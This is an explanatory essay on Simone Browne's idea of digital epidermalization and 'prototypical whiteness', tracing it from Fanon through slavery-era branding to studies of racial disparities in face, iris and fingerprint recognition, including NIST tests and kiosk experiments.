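# Simone Browne on digital epidermalization, biometrics and "prototypical whiteness"

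## What Browne means by digital epidermalization

In surveillance studies, digital epidermalization is Simone Browne's term for imposing race on a person's body by turning that body into machine-readable data. Browne teaches sociology and African diaspora studies at the University of Texas at Austin, according to Penn State's *Simone Browne*. Browne argues that biometric technologies, which recognise people by bodily features such as the face, finger or iris, sort people along racial lines and work best on light skin, the unstated standard that Browne calls "prototypical whiteness".

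In *Digital Epidermalization* (2010), Browne made the argument about passports, identity cards and border control. Her book *Dark Matters* (2015) extended it to the earlier marking and listing of enslaved people.

### How a biometric system works

Every biometric system starts by capturing an image of a face, a fingertip or an eye with a camera or sensor. Software then has to find the relevant part of the image. For faces, this step is called face detection, and all later steps depend on it because the software discards everything outside the region it marks as a face. From that region it computes a list of numbers called a template. In current face recognition, a neural network produces the template, and its developers train it to give similar numbers for photographs of the same person and dissimilar numbers for photographs of different people. The first capture of a person is called enrolment,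 and the operator keeps the resulting template for later use.

When the person appears again, the software makes a new template and scores its similarity to the old one. A score at or above a threshold the operator chose in advance counts as a match. In verification, the software compares the new template with a single record, as at an airport gate that checks whether a traveller is the passport's rightful holder. In identification, it compares the template with every record in a database, as when police search for the name that belongs to a face.

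Biometric systems can fail before they compare anything. Bad lighting can leave a face with too little contrast for the software to detect it, and years of manual work can wear down the ridges of a finger. If no usable template results, engineers call this a failure to enrol. This error is easy to overlook because matching statistics exclude people without a template. During comparison, a false non-match occurs when two captures of one person score below the threshold, and a false match occurs when captures of two different people score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

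The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If comparing two strangers has probability *p* of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search through *N* strangers produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in 100,000, a single verification check almost never produces a false match, but a search through 100,000 strangers' records produces at least one about 63 per cent of the time.

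Race can enter through the camera's exposure settings, the choice of training photographs, or the use of a single threshold for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It can also enter later, when an officer decides how to act on the software's result. Browne's concept covers all of this, so it is broader than a claim about error rates.

### Fanon on the train

The term "epidermalization" comes from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon describes a train journey in France during which a white child calls out, "Look, a Negro!" Fanon is amused at first, but the child repeats the words and then tells his mother that he is frightened, and Fanon can no longer laugh. Until then he had what phenomenologists call a corporeal schema, an unthinking sense of where his body is and what it can do. In the passage, as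 quoted in Saldanha's *Reontologising race* (2006), that schema crumbles and "a racial epidermal schema" takes its place. Fanon now has to live in his body as the other passengers see it, and he feels answerable for his race and his ancestors as well as for himself. His skin was what counted in that carriage, though Saldanha, a geographer, points out that the child might have noticed a suitcase, a coat or a way of standing.

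In *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, Browne (2015) defines epidermalization as "the imposition of race on the body". The key word is "imposition". Browne follows the theorist Sylvia Wynter in comparing two English titles for Fanon's chapter. "The Fact of Blackness" can suggest that blackness is an objective property. "The Lived Experience of the Black", which is closer to the French, directs attention to what other people do to someone and how that feels. Browne's argument about machines depends on the second reading, because if race were simply a fact on the surface of the skin, a scanner that registered it would be working correctly.

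In lectures at the University of Tunis, of which only notes survive, Fanon also described modern life as the *mise en fiches de l'homme*, the putting of people on record through time sheets, identity papers and dossiers. Browne recounts that Fanon discussed factory punch clocks, supervisors who listened in on telephone operators, and cameras in American department stores that watched the sales clerks as well as possible thieves. He called this control by quantification and listed its effects on workers, including insomnia, fatigue and accidents. The step from skin to data is therefore closer to Fanon's own work than it may seem, although he never combined the two ideas.

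### Gilroy's hope and Browne's reply

Browne also draws on "epidermal thinking", the British theorist Paul Gilroy's term for the habit of seeing and knowing people by their skin. In the 1990s, Gilroy noticed that racial thought had begun to move from the skin to the cell. Gilroy (1995), in *The status of difference*, criticised writers who credited melanin with special powers or held that Black people carry ancestral memories in their flesh. Gilroy suspected that cells would not support these writers' idea of racial difference, since cells from two people who look alike may differ in ways that matter, which the racial types of the eighteenth century cannot account for.

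In *Against Race* (2000), Gilroy turned this suspicion into a hope. *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race* (Chun, 2009) gives the most persuasive version of the reasoning. Modern racial thinking treats visible features such as skin as supposedly revealing a person's inner nature. New instruments can examine the inside of the body directly, at a scale where no racial boundary is visible, so those features no longer have anything to signify. In a passage that Saldanha quotes, Gilroy predicted that race would undergo "a gradual withering away arising from growing irrelevancy", as medicine came to depend on things that racial categories do not track.

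Reviewers doubted Gilroy's argument. One, in Times Higher Education's *Nice idea, shame about nano-politics*, objected that skin is still our largest and most visible organ, and Campos expected people to find other grounds for discrimination once the old ones had gone. Neither objection weakens Gilroy's argument much, because he had already warned that taking "races" apart is different from getting rid of racism. The more serious problem is that race can become fixed in the data. Gilroy granted that genomics might "reify" race as code, or turn it into a thing, and Saldanha, siding with the theorist Donna Haraway on this point, thinks it does. Chun describes how race had already returned to biology and medicine, through invisible genetic differences, as a way to trace ancestry and assess disease risk.

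Browne's reply starts from the same worry but concerns other machines. She argues that people can convert a body into numbers and still sort it by race, and that the numbers make the sorting look impartial. She writes that her aim is "not to re-ontologize race", that is, not to restore it as a real division in nature. Here she disagrees with Saldanha, also a critic of Gilroy, who does want to treat race as something real and bodily.

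According to Knowt's *AMCULT Reading*, a set of student notes on the 2010 article, one of Browne's examples is the Automated Targeting System, which the United States used in 2006 to give travellers risk scores. The system drew on payment records and on seating and meal preferences, which could include a request for a halal meal. Such a request can partly substitute for a record of the traveller's race. Browne uses the philosopher David Theo Goldberg's phrase "raceless racism" for this kind of indirect discrimination, which never mentions race. Din and Magnet, who cite Browne, add that some bodies cannot produce a biometric image, and they treat such failures as evidence against the technology's reputation for objectivity.

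This answers Gilroy only in part. He was writing about genes and molecules, whereas face recognition, fingerprint readers and iris cameras mostly record the outside of the body, so a camera that performs badly on dark skin is no evidence about what happens at the molecular scale. Browne does defeat a looser version of Gilroy's hope, that digitisation by itself takes people's attention off the skin. That version is the one that matters at a border, where checks don't examine molecules.

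Digital epidermalization also differs from what Fanon describes because it can be imposed on people without their knowledge. On the train, Fanon knows what is happening to him, and that knowledge is a large part of the harm. A traveller with a high risk score may never learn of it, which makes the imposition harder to notice and contest.

In *Dark Matters*, Browne places digital epidermalization within a broader idea, "racializing surveillance". She uses this term for occasions when surveillance hardens boundaries between racial groups, often leading to discriminatory treatment. She takes an example from the media scholar John Fiske, in which white men who stand on a street corner, talk and pass something from hand to hand attract no attention, while Black men who do the same attract the police. The example involves no special equipment. Biometrics is one of several settings for racializing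 surveillance, and Browne says explicitly that the practices change with time and place.

### The removal of Berna Cruz

The 2010 article centres on a case from 27 January 2003. Berna Cruz, a Canadian citizen and a native of Thiruvananthapuram in southern India, was changing planes at Chicago's O'Hare airport on her way home to Toronto. Jain (2003), in *INS harasses Indo-Canadian woman*, reported that an officer of the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) called her passport photograph "funky" and took her to a separate room. Officials there asked how she could have a Latin name, and did not believe her when she explained that her family came from Goa, a former Portuguese colony where such names are common. They told her she would go to jail or back where she came from, refused to let her call Canadian diplomats, and put her on a Kuwaiti airliner.

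Knowt lists further questions from Canadian press coverage: why her name was not Singh, what a toonie is (the Canadian two-dollar coin), and whether she had bought the passport in Sri Lanka. Cruz was also carrying an Ontario driving licence, an Ontario health card and a letter from her employer. The officers tore out the first page of the passport and stamped the others "expedited removal". The captain of the Kuwaiti aircraft helped her reach Canadian officials in Dubai, who established that the passport was genuine and issued an emergency one. The blog How to Save the World quoted a Canadian report that the INS had photographed and fingerprinted her and barred her from the United States for five years, and that she needed four days to get home.

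Expedited removal gave the officers unusual freedom. Migration Policy Institute's *DHS Modifies Border and Visitor Policies* describes it as a procedure, created by a 1996 law, that lets inspectors deport people without a hearing before an immigration judge. A supervisor had to approve the order, which was the only check, according to Miami New Times. Officers at O'Hare had used the procedure wrongly before Cruz's case. The law review article *Expedited Removal at U.S. Borders* opens with Gregorio Diaz, a United States citizen of Mexican descent. An INS inspector at O'Hare deported him to Mexico in February 1998, even though he had shown proof of citizenship. Diaz lost his job before he could return.

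According to Knowt, officials said the issue in the Cruz case was her document, not the colour of her skin. But Kaumudi Online's *US Congress members for probe on roughing up of Indo-Canadian* (2003) reported that Representative Joseph Crowley and ten other members of Congress asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to investigate. According to the same report, Cruz's problem was that the officials thought she did not "look Canadian".

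Both descriptions could be true. The officers may sincerely have doubted the passport, and they may have doubted it because they thought the name, face and nationality did not match. Their questions suggest this, since asking a woman why she is not called Singh does not help establish whether her passport is forged. The questions also show that skin was only part of the reason for their suspicion. Much of it came from her name and presumed origin, which the word "epidermalization" describes less well than it describes Fanon's encounter on the train.

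The case is weak evidence about biometrics, though, because people, not a machine, misread Cruz. It supports a premise of Browne's argument, that an identity document works only if someone accepts it, and that this person may be considering the bearer's race while examining the document. It does not show that turning bodies into data makes this worse.

A biometric passport might even have helped her. Its chip holds the photograph and personal details under the issuing government's digital signature, so a chip reader at the desk can confirm that Canada issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. A camera can then compare the traveller with the photograph. If the officers' doubts were about forgery, passing both checks should have resolved them.

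The officers already had ways to check Cruz's passport, which is a problem for this more hopeful version. They had her other papers in front of them, and Gurbax Malhi, a Canadian member of parliament, complained that they could have kept her at the airport while the consulate verified the passport. They chose not to ask. An officer who won't call a consulate may also refuse to believe a chip, and a false non-match would have given that officer a technical-sounding reason to doubt her. According to the notes, Browne leaves open whether biometric passports would curb border guards' discretion or entrench it. The Cruz case can't settle that question, but one could study it by counting how often officers at different airports further question travellers whose biometrics match, and comparing the rates across groups of travellers.

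The only use of biometrics in the case came at the end, when the INS took Cruz's fingerprints after it had made its decision. If the agency filed those prints with the removal order, a later scan could identify her without any technical error and still flag her as a person with a false passport. The case is probably most useful to Browne's argument as an illustration of how accurate recognition can preserve a racial misjudgement for longer than the officer would remember it.

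### Branding as a biometric technology

*Dark Matters* extends the argument back to transatlantic slavery. Browne defines "biometric" by its roots, "bio" for the body and "metric" for measurement, and finds biometric practice throughout that history. Slave owners and traders burned marks into people's skin. Browne examines this branding through the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an English planter in eighteenth-century Jamaica, who wrote there about an enslaved woman named Coobah, and through an 1863 photograph of Wilson Chinn, a branded man from Louisiana. She argues that the brand made a body identifiable as property that could be bought, sold and recovered after an escape, and that it anticipated the way passports and credit databases now sort people into categories with different entitlements.

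A brand is an odd biometric by an engineer's definition. Biometric systems measure a feature that the body already has and that differs from person to person. A brand adds a feature, and an owner could put the same one on many people, so it identified the owner better than the individual. Another of Browne's examples, the *Book of Negroes*, is closer to the modern sense. This British ledger of 1783 lists three thousand formerly enslaved people who left New York as the British evacuated the city after the American Revolution. Clerks noted bodily details beside the names, such as "3 scars in her face", that could later be compared with the living person. Being listed in the ledger determined who could sail.

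In *Digital Dark Matters*, a largely admiring review, Greene answers the most obvious objection to Browne's claim. He writes that no direct line of technical development runs from brands to facial recognition, and that the book does not depend on one. The two share a task: telling groups of people apart, putting a value on their lives, and storing the result where institutions can act on it. This reading saves the claim from the objection but limits what it can explain. A shared purpose helps explain why a government might want face recognition at a border, but not whether the cameras there misread anyone. Fingerprinting is a better candidate for a history in which the techniques themselves carry over, and Maguire, in *Biopower, racialization and new security technology*, traces it from its colonial uses to present-day security systems.

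Greene mildly criticizes Browne's cultural studies method for passing over sustained empirical work on any single form of racializing surveillance, and he would have liked more on the uneven geography that the Fugitive Slave Act produced. He excuses this in a book that sets out to redirect whole fields, and he calls its research "fastidious" on the *Book of Negroes* and on New York's lantern laws, which made enslaved people carry a light after dark. He finds the chapter on airports weakest because it drops the historical method and deals only with the present. That criticism is awkward for the theory of digital epidermalization, which is about the present and began with an airport. Browne also has to rely on other people's measurements of the machines, and many of those measurements come from the biometrics industry.

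## Prototypical whiteness and the machines that failed to see dark skin

In a passage of *Dark Matters* that Greene quotes, Browne writes that prototypical whiteness, the unstated standard of light skin, is "privileged in enrollment, measurement, and recognition processes". These processes cover everything a biometric system does. A camera set up for pale faces affects enrolment, a grey scale that suits pale eyes affects measurement, and a threshold tested mainly on white volunteers affects recognition. Browne adds that the standard is "reliant upon dark matter for its own meaning". By "dark matter" she means the bodies and body parts that give these systems trouble; people notice that a machine has a standard user only when someone else doesn't fit it.

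### Gordon, Dyer and Pugliese

The word "prototypical" comes from the philosopher Lewis Gordon, and Knowt traces Browne's use of it to a 2004 work. Gordon argues that racist societies not only treat white people better but also regard them as human beings in general and everyone else as a variation on them. Unlike a white person, a Black person in such a society has to ask others to recognise her as fully human, and to get that recognition she has to show that she resembles a model she had no part in choosing.

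Browne also borrows Gordon's phrase "the problematic of a denied subjectivity". The sociologist Alana Lentin, in *Black sousveillance against ‘prototypical whiteness’*, explains it as the idea that anything becomes permissible against people who supposedly have no point of view. Browne writes that biometric technologies produce "a truth about the racial body" that overrides what the person claims about herself.

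Gordon is concerned with recognition between people, and a face-matching program does not recognise anyone in his sense. Browne uses the work of the film scholar Richard Dyer to connect moral recognition with the optical kind. In *White* (1997), Dyer described how photographers and film-makers developed film stock, lamps, exposure and make-up with the white face as the usual subject. A cinematographer who lit a scene in the ordinary way therefore got detail in a white actor's face and could lose a Black actor's face in shadow. White people, Dyer wrote, "come to seem to have a special relationship to light". Nobody had to intend this result, because a competent technician could set the exposure for the faces that usually appeared and then use the same setting for those that seldom did.

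Joseph Pugliese, a cultural theorist at Macquarie University in Sydney, applied this kind of argument to biometrics in *Biometrics, infrastructural whiteness, and the racialized zero degree of nonrepresentation* (2007), three years before Browne's article. His term "infrastructural whiteness" refers to the calibration of cameras and scanners to white skin, which then becomes the standard for everyone. He thought this calibration was often unintentional and hard to notice. His "zero degree of nonrepresentation" is the extreme case, in which the device obtains no usable image of a person.

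Browne was not the first to say that engineers calibrate biometric devices to white skin. She adds the history of slavery and branding, and Gordon's claim about who counts as the ordinary human being. Pugliese's argument is mainly about capturing an image, but Browne also takes evidence from the work of engineers who had captured the image successfully and then wrote software to sort the faces by race and sex.

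### What the engineers reported

The oldest technical source is a 2002 handbook by the industry consultants Samir Nanavati, Michael Thieme and Raj Nanavati. According to Knowt, they listed the groups that biometric systems most often failed to enrol. For fingerprint systems, these were elderly people with faint ridges, workers and artisans who had worn their ridges down, and people of Asian or Pacific descent, especially women. For face recognition, they were very dark-skinned users, whose failed enrolments the consultants blamed on lighting and cameras that manufacturers had optimised for lighter skin.

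That explanation supports Browne's argument more than the failure itself does, because it attributes the fault to the equipment and comes from people who worked in the biometrics industry. But a practitioners' warning from more than twenty years ago can't establish how large the difference was or whether it persists.

Browne's second example is iris capture. The camera stores the eye as an image in 256 shades of grey, and very dark irises bunch together at one end of that scale.

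Her other sources deal with classification. Gao and Ai wrote software that classifies people by sex from photographs, and reported that it "is inclined to classify Africans as males and Mongoloids as females". Browne compares this to older racist science, which described Black women as masculine and Asian men as feminine. The comparison fits their vocabulary, since "Mongoloid" comes from that science, but it is less fair to their purpose, because they presented the tendency as a fault and proposed to correct it by having the program take ethnicity into account. But with this correction, a program that previously classified people only by sex also needs a racial label for them. Li, Zhou and Geng, whom Browne also cites, similarly used racial differences to tailor a biometric model.

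Lao and Kawade (2004) described searching a collection of faces by measured features, such as the spacing of the eyes or the thickness of the mouth, with an operator specifying the degree of each. Such a search uses no racial category, but an operator could choose the features with one in mind. Another report that Browne discusses uses the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise as prototypes of the Black male and the white male.

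### The grey-scale problem, with numbers

A grey-scale image of this kind records the brightness of each point as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Iris software detects fine texture in the coloured ring around the pupil, and it can use only the differences in brightness that the camera has recorded.

The brightness figures in this example are invented. One iris spans 140 grey levels, and a darker iris under the same lamp spans 30. If two neighbouring patches in each iris differ by 5 per cent of its range, they are 0.05 × 140 = 7 levels apart in the lighter iris and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 levels apart in the darker one.

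Every sensor also adds random noise. If the noise in each patch has a standard deviation of 2 levels, the noise in the difference between two patches has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8. Iris software typically reduces each such comparison to a single bit, which in this simplified version records which patch is brighter. If the noise is normally distributed, the wrong patch is recorded as brighter in about 0.7 per cent of captures of the lighter iris and 30 per cent of captures of the darker one.

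The effect grows when the person returns for a second capture. If noise reverses a bit with probability *q* at each capture, the two captures differ on that bit with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is about 1.3 per cent for the lighter iris and 42 per cent for the darker. Irises from two different people differ on roughly half their bits, and a typical system rejects a match when about a third or more differ. In this example, it would fail to recognise the dark-eyed person.

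Stretching the 30 levels to 140 after capture would not help, because it would stretch the noise in the same proportion. More light or averaging would help. Averaging 25 pixels in each patch, with independent noise in each pixel, would cut the noise to a fifth and the reversals in the darker iris to about 0.4 per cent. The problem therefore comes from an exposure that gives some eyes very few of the 256 shades, combined with software that can't compensate, rather than from the 256-shade limit itself.

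Most iris scanners avoid this problem by lighting the eye with near-infrared. Melanin, the pigment that makes eyes brown, absorbs visible light strongly but near-infrared much less, so a brown iris that looks almost featureless in an ordinary photograph shows plenty of texture in a near-infrared one. Browne's example is therefore a much weaker criticism of standard scanners, although it still applies to iris recognition with ordinary colour cameras.

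Howard and Etter reported in 2013 that iris systems were more likely to fail to identify Asian and African American people with brown eyes. Pigment isn't necessarily the cause of such failures, because eyelids and lashes can also hide part of the iris.

### From a webcam to an airport kiosk

In December 2009, Desi Cryer and Wanda Zamen, who worked together in Texas, posted a YouTube video about a Hewlett-Packard computer. Its webcam software could pan and zoom to keep a user's face in the picture. In the video, Cryer, who is Black, moves around and the picture stays still. When Zamen, who is white, steps in, the picture follows her, then stops when Cryer returns. He jokes that the computer is racist. Browne discusses the video in the closing pages of *Dark Matters*.

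Hewlett-Packard replied that the software used standard algorithms, which measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. The company thought the camera might have difficulty detecting that contrast when the user was poorly lit from the front. This is plausible, but it doesn't address the comparison that drew people to the video, since the light in the shop was enough for Zamen. How much light is "insufficient" depends on the face, and the company had released a product that needed more light for Cryer's face than for Zamen's. Still, one video of two people is not enough to establish the cause, because a webcam may adjust its exposure when a paler face enters the frame, and the two were not always in the same position.

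The company's description fits a method that the computer scientists Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. The software slides a window across the image, adds up the brightness in neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one sum from another. An early test checks whether the band across the eyes is darker than the band across the upper cheeks. Another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. The software discards a window as soon as it fails one stage. This makes the method fast, but the software can also discard a face with weak contrast around the eyes before it runs the later stages.

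This method was still in use at a travel kiosk in the 2020s. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two kiosks that were operating on a small scale and whose operators were preparing to use them more widely. The researchers asked 624 volunteers to stand in front of each kiosk, and measured the lightness of their skin with an instrument held to the temples. The first kiosk failed to obtain an acceptable picture of 2 people. The second, which used the Viola–Jones method from the free software library OpenCV, failed with 44.

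The second kiosk failed with nearly 18 per cent of the volunteers with the darkest skin and none of those with the lightest. Cook and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of skin tone from those of age, glasses and head coverings. For a bare-headed person of average age without glasses, the model predicted a failure rate of 8.03 per cent with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45 per cent with the lightest.

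The researchers ran three face detectors on the pictures from the better kiosk to find out whether the detector was responsible. OpenCV's older method missed 8.36 per cent of the faces, and a neural network missed none. The older method missed only 0.32 per cent on formal portraits of the same people, taken against a grey background without glasses or hats. A manufacturer who tested it on such portraits would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

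This is much better evidence than the webcam video, and the US Department of Homeland Security, which has an interest in such kiosks, paid for it. However, it comes from a staged test and does not record what happened to any real traveller. OpenCV can also run the neural network, so a remedy was available. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* quotes a warning from John Howard, one of the researchers: "Please don't use OpenCV in publicly facing applications that deal with faces". According to Cook and colleagues, people download the library's Python version more than half a million times a day.

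The consequences were potentially much more serious with CBP One, a phone app from US Customs and Border Protection. From January 2023, people in Mexico who wanted an appointment to seek asylum in the United States had to use the app, which required a live photograph of their face. The following month, the Guardian reported that the app was rejecting the faces of many Haitian and African applicants, according to aid groups at the border. Applicants whose photographs were rejected could not book an appointment and had to keep waiting in cities where kidnappers preyed on migrants.

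The reports are credible, because the older detectors do worst with a phone camera in poor light. But they are hard to weigh, because the app also crashed often and appointments ran out within minutes, so applicants of every colour had trouble with it. A table of rejected photographs by skin tone would have separated failures to detect dark skin from these general problems, but the government never published one. It stopped taking appointments through the app in January 2025.

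### Not being seen and being classified

A few months before the webcam video, the American sitcom *Better Off Ted* joked about the same fault. A company installs motion sensors that do not respond to dark-skinned employees, and a manager says the system can't be racist because "it's not targeting black people, it's just ignoring them" (quoted in Benjamin 2019). The joke depends on a real difference between being ignored by a sensor and being picked out by one, and a company can address the first complaint without addressing the second.

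Browne criticizes biometric systems both for sorting people and for failing to read them. In the abstract of the 2010 article, Browne writes of how the body "materializes with and against biometric technologies", which covers both complaints. In *Race and Computer Vision*, Monea similarly pairs the "hypervisibility and invisibility" of blackness.

Software that fails to find a face in a photograph cannot also classify that face. But the same person can meet both problems in one week, when a kiosk fails to find her face and a police search returns her picture because of the shape of her mouth. She wants the kiosk's camera to work, but she may well prefer that the police search didn't. Better lighting and a better detector would have solved Cryer's problem, but they would also have given clearer pictures to anyone who wanted to sort faces by race.

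Browne joins the complaints because she thinks both come from the same narrow idea of an ordinary person. This explanation fits Gao and Ai reasonably well. A program that learned to tell men from women mainly from one population will probably misjudge others, much as a camera adjusted to one range of skin tones will. The explanation fits the report with the two actors badly, because Tom Cruise appears there as an example of a white man, so whiteness is one of two labelled types rather than an unstated standard. That report is a clear case of digital epidermalization, but prototypical whiteness does little to explain it.

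The evidence for the two complaints also differs. Anyone can measure how often a kiosk fails by testing it on volunteers. The classification papers show only that engineers could sort faces by race or by features associated with it. Browne asks who would then have "access to movement and stability, and to other rights", and answering that requires evidence that a border agency or police force used the software this way. She reminds readers that biometric systems are "designed and operated by real people to sort real people", so such evidence would be in the instructions that agencies give their staff and the searches that staff run.

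### Whether "whiteness" is the right name

The 2002 handbook itself raises a difficulty for the term. A white bricklayer may be unable to enrol at a fingerprint reader that works perfectly for a Black office worker, because the problem is worn fingertips, not skin colour. Face checks can also exclude people for reasons other than skin colour. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes checks that ask people to blink to prove they are not photographs, which some acid attack survivors cannot do. In 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to such checks. In a survey by the charity Face Equality International, 58 per cent of respondents with facial differences who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never.

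Phillips and colleagues found in 2011 that face recognition algorithms developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces, while Western ones did better on white faces. This supports Browne's explanation that developers build for the people they have in mind, but it means that those people are not always white.

"Prototypical user" would describe the whole pattern better than "prototypical whiteness", with light skin as one of that user's features. One defence of the existing term is that Gordon never meant pigment alone. In many countries racial minorities do a disproportionate share of the manual work, so a fingerprint reader that rejects worn fingers will reject more of them. But who does which jobs has to be checked country by country, and it doesn't explain failures due to old age. According to Knowt, Browne herself sometimes writes of whiteness "or lightness", and "lightness" is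 more accurate for a camera.

The kiosk results show why light skin should still be named separately. In the model of Cook and colleagues, glasses raised the predicted failure rate for a person of average skin tone from 1.43 to 9.04 per cent, a slightly larger effect than the difference between the darkest and lightest skin. For someone of average age with glasses and no head covering, their published coefficients together give a failure rate of about 3 per cent with the lightest skin in the sample and about 38 per cent with the darkest. Operators can ask both travellers to take off their glasses, but the one with dark skin will still be more likely to fail.

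## Whether darker skin causes the errors

The kiosk test linked dark skin to the software's failure to find a face. Much of the public argument about face recognition concerns a different error, in which the software finds a face but gives it the wrong name. Browne attributes both errors to the use of light skin as the standard, while engineers usually explain them separately.

Leslie's *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) continues Dyer's history of film in a way that supports Browne. According to Leslie, the preference for light skin lasted into the era of digital cameras and reached the software that processes their pictures. When developers began to train that software on large collections of photographs, nearly all the collections contained too many white men. On this account, each stage keeps the standard of the one before, and people with dark skin face the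 same disadvantage several times.

Engineers reply that a badly exposed photograph, a gap in the training data and a badly chosen threshold are separate faults with separate remedies, and that products differ enormously. ID Tech Wire reports that in a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, Paravision's software identified Asian, Black and White volunteers with 100 per cent success. If one company can do this, errors on dark skin are avoidable.

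Both views blame training data, but they lead to different predictions. If light skin is the standard at every stage, all types of error should rise as skin gets darker, in every product. If the engineers are right, the worst-served group should change with the photograph, the developer and the type of error.

### From the lamp to the threshold

Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so under the same lighting, random sensor noise obscures more detail in a picture of a dark-skinned face, as in the iris example. The software may then find no face, fail to make a template, or produce a false non-match.

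Automatic exposure can make this worse. The simplest kind adjusts the exposure so that the average brightness of the whole scene is a middle grey. It shortens the exposure when the background is a white wall, so a dark face comes out nearly black, and lengthens it when the background is a dark curtain, which can wash out a pale face. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both faults as causes of false non-matches. It also lists a cause unrelated to skin, a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall or short.

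Training data mainly affects false matches. If the training photographs include few West African women, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, so it gives different women similar templates even in perfect lighting.

Using the same threshold for everyone turns differences in scores into differences in errors. If one group's scores are higher, both for two pictures of the same person and for pictures of two different people, that group gets more false matches and fewer false non-matches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that operators use a single threshold because a system usually can't adjust itself to whoever is in the photograph.

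The causes can be partly told apart by the errors they produce. Poor light should cause missed faces and false non-matches in bad photographs, while gaps in the training data should cause false matches in good ones.

### Gender Shades

The best-known test, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, measured how well commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ labelled faces as female or male. It did not measure any of the errors described above. Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had earlier found that face detection software missed her face until she put on a white mask. Two existing test collections consisted of about 80 and 86 per cent lighter-skinned people, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded the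 members' skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The least accurate one mislabelled more than one in three of them, in a task where guessing would be right half the time. IBM replied that it was about to release a new version with different training data.

This is good evidence that companies sold products without checking them on dark-skinned women. It is weaker evidence that skin causes the errors, because Senegalese and Finnish politicians differ in more than skin, and because the programs did better on dark-skinned men. Like the work of Gao and Ai, it also concerns sorting faces, not identifying people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that critics had widely cited such studies against face recognition, which the studies had not tested.

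### Missed faces and false non-matches

Cook, Howard and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of skin tone in a 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security. They measured how much light volunteers' skin reflected, then had them use eleven commercial systems. Volunteers with darker skin took longer to use the systems, and two pictures of the same volunteer received lower similarity scores if that person had darker skin. Reflectance predicted these effects better than self-reported race did, as one would expect if the cause is optical. But the effect of reflectance on the scores varied between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one.

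Grother and colleagues at NIST did not measure skin tone, but the scale of their test partly makes up for that. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American police, visa, immigration and border files. In police mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates of false non-match, followed by white people. In border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false non-match rates than others.

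The most likely reason is that police photographers follow a standard meant to produce good images across races, while border officers work quickly in whatever light they have. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of photos show different people. Grother and colleagues also warned that the mugshot result might reflect how much time had passed between pictures, since ageing makes people harder to match. The differences between groups were usually less than threefold.

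Browne's claim is strongest for these failures. Dark faces are at a disadvantage when the person setting up the camera does not plan for them, and the disadvantage shrinks or disappears when someone does. It therefore comes from the set-up, as her reading of Fanon requires.

### False matches in good photographs

False matches follow a different pattern. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates in high-quality application photographs often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times the rate of men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged people.

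This ordering doesn't follow skin darkness. Many East Asian people have skin about as light as Europeans', and women's skin doesn't darken enough with age to explain why two old women are easier to confuse than two middle-aged women.

Other studies support the same conclusion. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology, whose work Grother and colleagues summarise, found that African Americans in mugshots had more false matches than white people but fewer false non-matches. Under-exposure would have increased their false non-matches, so the result is consistent with similarity scores being higher for the whole group. In 2020 Krishnapriya, Bowyer and colleagues tested skin tone directly by comparing false matches among African Americans of different skin tones, and found no clear evidence that darker skin raised the rate. Lighting also affects how dark skin looks in a photograph, which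 makes skin tone hard to judge reliably, so their result does not prove that skin tone has no effect.

NIST's 2025 explanation is that developers have not trained their algorithms on diverse enough data or to equalise false match rates. NIST's current search test uses a database of 727,975 border photographs. With one algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not on file returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as a search for an eastern European woman. The database held over three times as many East Asian women, which explains part of the gap, but the rate per comparison was still roughly 60 times as high. For West African women, the estimated rate per comparison was about 60 times the eastern European women's with one algorithm and about 4 times with another. The women's skin was the same in both cases, so most of the larger gap must come from the software.

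### One face against 10,000 records

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes the industry's main objection to such ratios, which is that an error rate a hundred times higher than another can still be very low. Only four of 116 algorithms in the mugshot test had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group. The objection is fair for a phone or passport gate but is a poor defence of a search, where the risk of a false match grows with the size of the database.

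An example with invented rates shows why. In group A, photographs of two different people falsely match once in a million comparisons, and in group B once in 100,000. An officer searches a database of 10,000 records for someone who is not in it. All the records come from that person's own group. By the usual formula, the chance that the search returns at least one wrong person is about 1.0 per cent for a face from group A and 9.5 per cent for one from group B.

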